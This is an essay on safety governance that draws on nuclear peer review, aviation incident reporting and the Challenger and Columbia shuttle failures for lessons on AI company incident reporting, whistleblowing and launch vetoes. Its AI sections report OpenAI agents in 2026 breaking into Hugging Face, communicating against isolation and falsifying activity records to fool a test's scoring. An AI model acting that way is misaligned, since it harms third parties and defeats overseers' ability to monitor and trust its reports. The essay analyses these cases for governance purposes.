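American reactors have run far better since INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical reactor produced 63% of what it would have produced at full power all year (its capacity factor) and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, according to INPO, the median capacity factor was above 91% and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a typical year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

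Those figures come from the body that claims credit for them, and capacity factor measures productivity more than safety. David and colleagues used a measure closer to safety, the risk that a running reactor will have to stop unexpectedly. More than 70% of the unplanned outages in their data began with a "scram", a rapid shutdown that puts extreme stress on the equipment and can cause further faults.

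They followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991, through 5,349 periods of operation. Simply counting outages would mislead, because a reactor that is already shut cannot fail, and one that has just restarted after long repairs is more likely to. So they used a proportional hazards model, which estimates the risk of an outage at each moment while the reactor is running:

*h*(*t*) = *λ*(*t*) × exp(*α* + *xβ*)

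Here *λ*(*t*) is the baseline risk after the reactor has run for time *t*, *α* is a number for each plant in each period, and *xβ* adjusts for things such as the time since refuelling and the length of the last outage. Comparing values of *α* shows how much riskier one plant or period was than another, other things being equal.

The average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91 than in 1976–79. The fall was statistically significant at 27 of the 47 plants, and no plant got significantly worse. Twelve of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest.

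David and colleagues think the safety reforms probably contributed a lot to this improvement. Plants usually improve quickly when they are new and slowly later on, but these improved faster in their second decade. The gains were also largest at the worst plants, where the NRC and INPO had most reason to concentrate. This second argument is weaker, because the worst plants would have gained most even if every plant had halved its risk. Some of them may also have been unlucky before 1979, in which case they would probably have improved without the reforms. David and colleagues reject that idea because the best plants did not get worse, but a general improvement could have hidden their return to the average.

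Even if the reforms worked, it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. At the same time, the NRC changed its rules, inspected more often, demanded more detailed reports and closed several plants for years. Between 1979 and 1989 the industry increased its training staff eightfold, under pressure from both bodies. Every utility joined INPO almost at once, so there is no comparison group like the one Hausman had. David and colleagues say their results cannot settle the question, and in their summary they describe the improvements as "NRC-led".

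Other assessments of INPO are more favourable but no more conclusive. Wolak and Taylor compare nuclear power with finance and count INPO's monitoring and incentives among the reasons nuclear power has managed risk better. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model depends on an assumption about how the plants would have performed without INPO.

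Outage records can also make a plant look safer than it is. Before the accident, the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants, although it had the same valve flaw as its twin. At Millstone, according to David and colleagues, the risk at units 1 and 2 fell by more than half between 1976–79 and 1986–91, when Northeast Utilities was already following its low-cost strategy.

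### What the inspectors missed

Northeast Utilities belonged to INPO throughout the decade in which Millstone declined, so peer evaluation failed to stop a determined management there. Outsiders can't easily tell how common such failures are, because INPO and its members keep the evaluation reports confidential. Blandford and May defend this confidentiality in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*. They argue that operators discuss early mistakes frankly only in private, and that lessons about operating procedures become public even though the ratings do not. But without the ratings, outsiders cannot check whether a good grade predicts a safe plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too gently, and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

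Both bodies failed at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors prepared an emergency order to shut it down because they were worried about corrosion. Senior officials held off, partly to spare the plant's finances, according to a report by the NRC's inspector general described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. Early in 2002, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water.

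INPO called the discovery a "defining moment" and blamed the plant's safety culture. It told every station in the country to discuss the case with its managers and identify any abnormal condition it could not readily explain. From 2003 it also sent specialist teams to look for this kind of corrosion. By INPO's own account, though, similar leaks had been causing trouble since the early 1980s, and some had corroded important parts. Visitors from other plants are a good defence against one plant's bad habits, but they may not notice those their own plants share.

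Japan had both a nuclear regulator and an industry peer-review body before March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that it had come to serve the industry it oversaw, a problem known as regulatory capture. The peer-review body, which the utilities had founded in 2005, had less influence over chief executives than INPO did and no strong regulator to back it. The utilities replaced it in 2012 with one modelled more closely on INPO. A single accident with a natural trigger cannot show that a stronger body would have got the sea wall raised, but Japan's experience does show that an industry can have peer reviews without INPO's influence over executives or its regulatory backing.

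Rees's argument also applies across borders. As Camacho notes, the Fukushima accident halted the revival of nuclear power that many had expected in the United States and prompted Germany to close all its reactors.

### Newcomers who have not joined

In April 2026, Camacho reported that several reactor start-ups were hesitating to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a US Department of Energy pilot programme for new kinds of reactor, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year, three others said they might join, and the other four did not answer.

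This was more hesitation than refusal, since INPO's supplier programme already had 11 reactor vendors and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Some of the doubts were reasonable. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. INPO had also built its methods around large plants, and a two-week visit by a team of 20 might be a heavy burden on a small one.

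Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho more bluntly that these companies are trying to make money and will question anything that does not directly help. An established operator can compare its dues with the savings from avoiding scrams, but a company that has never run a reactor has no such savings to consider. Place says that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million, so a reactor that used to have six a year could save $60 million by avoiding them, against dues of about $1 million.

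A start-up with one design and few assets also has less to lose, yet an accident at its first reactor could threaten utilities that own dozens. The older companies therefore depend more on the start-up's safety than it does on theirs, and INPO cannot suspend a company that never joined. Insurers may have more influence, since they refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

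Meanwhile, in March 2026 the NRC approved changes that would cut its annual hours of direct inspection at nuclear plants by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified such plans partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The existing utilities may have a strong safety culture, but it developed under a regulator that was willing to close plants for years, and the start-ups have not been through that.

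### Lessons for AI companies

Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from October 2026, argues that the largest AI companies have become hostages of one another and should regulate themselves as nuclear operators did. But his examples describe a pressure to race, in which one company pushes ahead recklessly and the others may feel compelled to follow. That pressure makes cooperation harder. The utilities Rees describes feared instead that the public would punish all of them for one company's accident. AI companies may come to fear that too, but a careful one could also hope to win a disgraced rival's customers, which a regional utility could not.

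Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) make the case more cautiously in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power for the Frontier Model Forum, which frontier developers founded, and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can reduce the risks of frontier AI by using the companies' own expertise and resources, without overburdening them.

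INPO supports the point about expertise, since it recruits people whom a government agency could not afford. But membership is more of a burden than the small dues suggest. A member has to let its peers examine its plant for two weeks, and its chief executive has to listen while INPO's president reads the grade aloud to the rest of the industry. AI companies would find it easier to join a consortium that spared them this discomfort, but they would also find it easier to ignore. Simpson and colleagues address five of their seven recommendations to consortia and the other two to national regulators. Peach Bottom is a good reason to include the regulators, because its managers resisted their peers for more than two years and gave way only after the government had shut the plant.

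## How did airlines get people to report mistakes, and can AI companies do the same?

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, nobody had warned the plant's operators that the kind of valve that stuck open there had already done so at another plant. US airlines had a similar failure of communication in December 1974. It led to a reporting system that depends on pilots admitting their own mistakes. Until then, pilots had good reason to keep quiet about them.

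### A warning that stayed at United

On 1 December 1974, crosswinds in Washington forced TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles airport. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this as permission to descend at once to their final approach altitude. The plane hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of the airport, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's newsletter on aviation safety, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, blamed confusion over air traffic terminology and a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly.

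The investigators also learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain in the dark. The crew discovered this after landing and told United's new safety programme, which sent a notice to all the company's pilots. According to Aviation Safety, a magazine for pilots, the notice wasn't sent outside United. United's information did reach the FAA, the aviation regulator, according to NASA's (2017) history of the case, but there was no way to pass it on to TWA. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reports that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

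The crew had reported the problem and their employer had listened, but nobody was responsible for working out what the report meant for every other airline that flew into Dulles.

### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but soon decided that pilots would be more open with someone who could not suspend their licences. It asked NASA, which knows a great deal about aviation but has no authority to punish anyone in it, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA runs the system, while the FAA still pays for it and grants the protection from penalties (NASA, 2021).

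Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all send reports. They write their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. A NASA analyst reads the report, may call the reporter with questions, and removes anything that could identify a person or company, for example by replacing an airport's name with "ZZZ". NASA then returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and destroys the original report, according to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site. Most reports end up in a public database without names. Reports of accidents or crimes are not confidential, and NASA refers them to the authorities with the names attached.

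The magazine Flying tells its readers that a report filed within ten days can protect them from penalties for minor violations. The FAA's full terms are narrower. It may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of the following are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
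- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

These terms are an early example of what safety specialists call a just culture, in which honest mistakes that people report go unpunished, while reckless or deliberate acts do not. They also give a selfish pilot a reason to report. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, the penalty is a 60-day suspension, and the FAA has a one-in-ten chance of noticing. A pilot who stays silent faces an average of six days' suspension. Confessing to a regulator that punishes everyone would bring the full 60. Reporting to NASA takes a little paperwork and reduces the expected suspension to zero, because the protection still applies if the FAA finds out some other way.

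### What airlines added

Airlines later set up their own programmes on the same principle. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes them as a variation on the agency's system. In a typical Aviation Safety Action Program, a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and the pilots' union decides by consensus whether to accept a report. If it does, the pilot may need more training but does not face a suspension. The committee rejects reports that involve deliberate violations, crimes, alcohol, drugs or falsification. Airlines can act on these reports faster than on NASA's because they know which of their routes and procedures each report concerns.

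Pilots can only report what they notice, and the United crew did not notice their mistake until they had landed. Many airlines therefore also collect data from routine flights and look for warning signs, such as approaches that were too fast or too steep. FAA rules stop the agency from using this data to punish a pilot, except for a crime or a deliberate act. Airlines can use the data to see how often something happens, and pilots' reports to help understand why.

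Since the late 1990s, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team has done much of the work of turning this information into changes across the whole industry. Its members, who come from airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, study accidents and warning signs together. They estimate which changes would prevent the most deaths, agree on a list, and mostly carry it out voluntarily. The team's initial goal, set by a White House commission, was to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years. The FAA says that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

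### An investigator with no rules of its own

United's warning came to light because accident investigators looked for it. At the time, the NTSB was part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department without fear. That independence matters in cases like TWA 514, where the FAA's own controllers might have been at fault and the board's members disagreed about whether to blame them or the crew.

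The US National Transportation Safety Board has five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three may come from the same party. The board can demand evidence, choose what to investigate and publish what it finds, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. It makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to those it receives. People suing for damages cannot use the board's reports as evidence, so witnesses have less reason to worry that speaking candidly will cause their employer to lose a lawsuit. The board relies on airlines and manufacturers for technical help, which gives them a chance to influence an investigation, although they do not write its conclusions.

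### How much did reporting achieve?

Reporting cannot account for the whole 83% fall. The FAA attributes it to new aircraft, new regulations and other activities as well as to the safety team. The White House commission also set its target just after 1996, when two crashes of American airliners killed 340 people, so almost any later period would have looked better.

The earlier record offers even less evidence that reporting made flying safer. NASA's reporting system opened in 1976, but Savage found that accident rates fell much more slowly in the 1980s than in the 1970s. They might have fallen even more slowly without the system. Even the decline in crashes like TWA 514 has another explanation, because after that accident the FAA required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

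The benefits that can be traced to reporting are more modest. NASA has sent out alerts about a failing gyroscope in a Boeing 747's autopilot, ambiguous taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana, and false ground warnings in California. These are hazards that someone could fix before an accident. Researchers have also used the reports to study fatigue, automation and teamwork in the cockpit, according to NASA. Nobody knows how many accidents the fixes prevented. The number of reports can't be used to measure this, because it may rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when pilots become more trusting. Some pilots also file mainly for the immunity, according to the AOPA article, so the database over-represents mistakes that carry a penalty.

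### Would an AI engineer be safe to report?

Reporting worked in aviation because people who reported mistakes had protection, they trusted whoever received their reports, somebody analysed the reports, and they could see that the reports led to changes. The AI industry has so far only partly met each of these conditions.

Much of the evidence comes from the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED.

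Protection is harder to arrange for an AI engineer than for a pilot. A pilot mainly worries about the FAA, which can promise to be lenient. An engineer has no licence to lose and worries about being fired. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, passed in 2025, forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose serious dangers. The largest developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share summaries with its officers and directors every quarter. Sharing these summaries would help with one of the problems Vaughan found at NASA, where bad news was played down as it was passed up to senior managers. An employee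 who wins a retaliation lawsuit can also recover attorney's fees, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*.

The protection is narrow, though. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Unless the company has broken SB 53, the disclosure must also concern a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

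SB 53 also differs from the aviation system in that it protects whistleblowers, who usually accuse someone else, whereas most people who report to NASA are admitting their own mistakes. If an engineer left a test environment badly secured, noticed the next morning and told a manager, SB 53 would not protect them unless the mistake created a danger on that enormous scale. AI companies could adopt a just culture for such cases without waiting for a law, since the punishment the engineer fears would come from their own managers.

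The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is broader in one respect. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate against any worker who gives the authorities information about serious risks from their models, and to remind staff of the company's whistleblower policy every year. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

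### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details but said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

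The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

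Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and nobody independent has ruled publicly on the dispute. A company with valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, including safety researchers. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the punishment itself. In an airline's programme, a union and a regulator would have helped decide whether the researchers had made an honest mistake or broken the policy deliberately.

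SB 53 might not have helped the researchers even if their account is correct. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not disclosures to METR or a rival company. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's reasons were good, because colleagues deciding whether to speak up know little except that three safety researchers lost their jobs.

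### Which incidents the state hears about

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the definition's four parts require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, damage from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

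A near miss harms no one. United's crew landed safely in October 1974, so a rule like California's first three categories would not have required them to file a report.

The state says the Hugging Face incident did not have to be reported either. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the fourth category might apply, but could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. As they point out, reports are meant to supply that kind of information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report is mandatory. New York and Illinois use the same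 definition.

Sixteen days after the hearing, METR reported that agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 7% of the activity records it examined, though all the examples were small and easy to spot. This does not settle the legal point, because Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the test's automated scoring. But officials ruled on the threshold before some of the most relevant evidence was public.

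Even the reports California receives may contain very little. Companies fill in a form with the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU's code has more detailed deadlines, which depend mostly on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

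California has published no figures on the reports it has received. Its first yearly summary, which will combine incidents and remove names, is due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

The office that receives these reports is also less separate from the enforcer than NASA is from the FAA. It may pass them to other state agencies. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the attorney general also receives employees' reports. The law exempts both kinds of report from public records requests, but a company gets no leniency for coming forward. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, the attorney general announced an investigation. That may well have been the right response to a break-in at another company,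 but it also gives other developers a reason to say less about incidents that nobody else has noticed.

Copying NASA's terms would solve only part of this. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides the pilot because hundreds of thousands of people work in American aviation. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so readers could often guess which one had written an anonymous report. Leniency would also be a weaker incentive. The FAA controls the penalty that pilots fear most, but SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and a large developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million. Such a company has more to fear from lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment, which no state agency can waive.

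### METR's six days at OpenAI

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI didn't pay them, but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

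The agreement of 29 July covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigators got about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most with small gaps, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI provided more than the original agreement required. The first batch had only about 285 records, and when METR reported that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied many more.

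There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had to delegate most of it to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack.

METR published its report on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test scored them more than to steal the answers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the investigation. METR could say whether it thought anything important was missing, and it said that nothing was, apart from gaps it marked in the text.

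| | NTSB after an airliner crash | METR after the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The board, under federal law | OpenAI and METR, by agreement |
| Who chooses the questions | The board | OpenAI and METR |
| Access to evidence | The board can demand it | OpenAI supplied it |
| Control over publication | The board | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Can examine the company's own failures | Yes | No |

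The last difference matters most. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. If the NTSB had investigated TWA 514 on these terms, it could have explained why the crew descended, but it could not have found out whether anyone had ignored a warning.

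The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal that went further. It called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, those researchers would ask whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take months.

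METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might make developers less willing to invite investigators. It says this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this problem, because airlines can't refuse its investigations. Still, METR was able to investigate much more than any outsider could have without OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI deserves some credit for agreeing to an investigation that no law required.

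### Do the warnings lead to changes?

The Hugging Face incident may have had an early warning comparable to the United near miss. OpenAI said in August that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and METR notes that other companies' agents have done similar things. If developers had been exchanging reports of such behaviour in the spring, one of them might have recognised the danger sooner. This is speculation, since a company that knew about the behaviour might still not have expected it to lead to a break-in. But systems like NASA's exist to share early warnings, and SB 53 did not require anyone to report this behaviour.

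According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI paused parts of its training after the incident and in August asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Newsom ordered new safety regulations in September. In November, his office announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That same month, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urged the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

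Arnold and Llerena suggest that a better rule might cover events that were unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would keep most reports simple, give companies more time for the less urgent ones, and let companies combine and anonymise reports so that nobody suffers for looking for problems. They also want states to share what they learn with the federal government and, where appropriate, with companies at risk. A California office could easily collect confidential reports and do nothing with them, as the FAA did with United's warning in 1974.

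## Who inside a company should be able to stop a launch?

A warning can prevent an accident only if it reaches someone who is able and willing to stop the work. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last launch in January 1986, engineers warned managers about the part that failed the next morning. They discussed the warning for more than two hours, but the launch went ahead.

### The night before *Challenger*

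Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the booster project. Approval for a flight passed through four levels. Thiokol certified its boosters, Marshall's project managers endorsed them, Arnold Aldrich approved the whole shuttle as programme manager, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, gave the final approval. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the night before the launch from the participants' testimony.

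On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They worried that the cold would harden the O-rings, making them seal the joint more slowly. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, compared using a cold O-ring to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. If the first ring took longer than about 170 milliseconds to seal the joint after ignition, the engineers could not count on the backup ring either.

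They put this to NASA in a teleconference that evening. Their best evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F, the coldest of any launch so far. Hot gas had blown past the first ring in both boosters and blackened the grease behind it. But gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which weakened the evidence that cold was to blame. When NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get the data since October.

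Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, rejected the reasoning. He later explained that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that adding one on the eve of a launch might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch if Thiokol objected.

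Thiokol therefore had a veto, at least in practice, but had given it up by 11 p.m. Its staff left the call for a discussion that was meant to take five minutes and lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using photographs and a sketch. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch, without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

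Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that they were not, and he couldn't. He noticed this reversal only days later.

The burden of proof can by itself decide an argument over a launch. Suppose the evidence about a cold joint is consistent with any risk of disaster between 1% and 20%, and everyone agrees that 5% is too much. Neither side can prove its case, so the shuttle flies if the engineers must prove that the risk is above 5%, and waits if the managers must prove that it is below 5%.

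The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, but Mason told investigators that Marshall's comments had made little difference to him. In either case, the people who could veto the launch worked for a company that depended on the customer they would have had to refuse.

Moore formally had the final say, but he, Aldrich and the launch director never heard about the argument. Early that evening, one Marshall manager had suggested alerting Aldrich, but another, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it. At about 11:30 p.m., Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to discuss rough seas that might delay the recovery of the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings because he considered the issue settled and a matter for his own level.

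NASA's safety staff had no part in this. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reports, in its chapter on what it called the silent safety programme, that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. The chief engineer at headquarters had a staff of 20 to oversee safety. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle, and another spent a tenth.

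### Safety staff paid by the programme they checked

The commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created an office whose head reported to the agency's administrator. After the shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the office had never had the direct authority or independent funding that the commission intended.

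NASA headquarters set safety policy, but the staff who applied it to the shuttle worked at NASA's centres. The shuttle programme bought their services, so it could decide how much checking to buy. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the programme and the headquarters safety office at the same time, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

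In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety body hold one of "three keys" to every launch, with NASA and its contractor holding the other two. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this imperfect and recommended an independent technical authority that would act long before launch day. The authority would write the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said in a report by Warwick.

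The power to define an anomaly matters because a launch-day veto is little use to someone who doesn't know about the problem. Aldrich testified after *Challenger* that the booster project did not log O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports reached him.

The board took its models from organisations with good records. The US Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, managers needed approval from two other bodies to adjust a requirement. Air Force launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company, had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The board did not adjust for differences between the rockets or their budgets, so independent checking may explain only part of that gap. Unlike any AI company, the submarine programme was also relatively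 immune to budget pressure.

The board predicted that people inside NASA would resist its changes. According to BTW Media, NASA did create independent engineering capacity and flew again in July 2005, after an outside task group judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 pre-flight recommendations. That flight also shed a large piece of foam. Before the next flight, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching, but the administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections on record but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

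The shuttle came back safely, though that does not prove Griffin was right. Unlike in 1986, the objectors were senior, their objections reached the head of the agency, and he had to overrule them openly.

### Five choices

A company that wants someone to be able to stop a launch has to decide whom that person reports to, who sets their budget, whether they can refuse a launch or only advise against it, who can overrule a refusal, and whether overruling it leaves a record.

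The shuttle's history is clearest about reporting lines and funding. Safety staff who report to the people building the product, or rely on them for money, can be honest and still have little effect. The accident investigation board found that the shuttle program's safety staff had to argue in meetings against people with more information and better means of analysis. An AI company could make the same mistake by paying for safety tests from the budget of the team that wants to release the model.

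The choice between a veto and advice is harder. Leaders can ignore advice, but someone with a veto who is blamed for accidents and never for delays will refuse too often. The Columbia board accepted that risk when it recommended a technical authority with no responsibility for schedule. Companies under competitive pressure may not accept it, and they may eventually remove a veto they resent. A rule that only the chief executive can overturn a refusal, and must do so in writing, may last longer.

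The written record matters because it ensures that an objection reaches people higher up. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies document safety objections, answer them in writing, and send them up by a route that bypasses the managers under pressure to release. Under such a rule in 1986, the recommendation not to launch below 53°F would have gone to Aldrich and Moore, whatever Thiokol's managers decided afterwards.

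### Three lines of defence

Someone also has to check the people with the power to stop a launch. Many large companies use three lines of defence, which divide responsibility for risk among those who run the work, those who oversee its risks, and internal auditors who check both. In an AI company, the teams that train and release models would form the first line. Safety and security teams would form the second, setting limits and testing whether models stay within them. Internal auditors would form the third and report to the board instead of management.

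Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues for internal auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and a board that hears about them only from executives may get an overly optimistic account. Auditors could find risk controls that don't work, tell the board how much risk the company is taking, and give whistleblowers someone to approach. Schuett also warns that audit slows work down, that executives can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Having auditors doesn't guarantee safety, since many banks had audit departments and risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis.

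An auditor might have caught a mistake made before the *Challenger* teleconference, even though an auditor would not have been on the call. From 1982, NASA classified the main booster joint as a part with no reliable backup, but most of the problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall described it as having one. A tracking system still contained the error more than five weeks after the accident. Anyone who compared the classification with the reports could have noticed the contradiction, even without knowing much about rockets.

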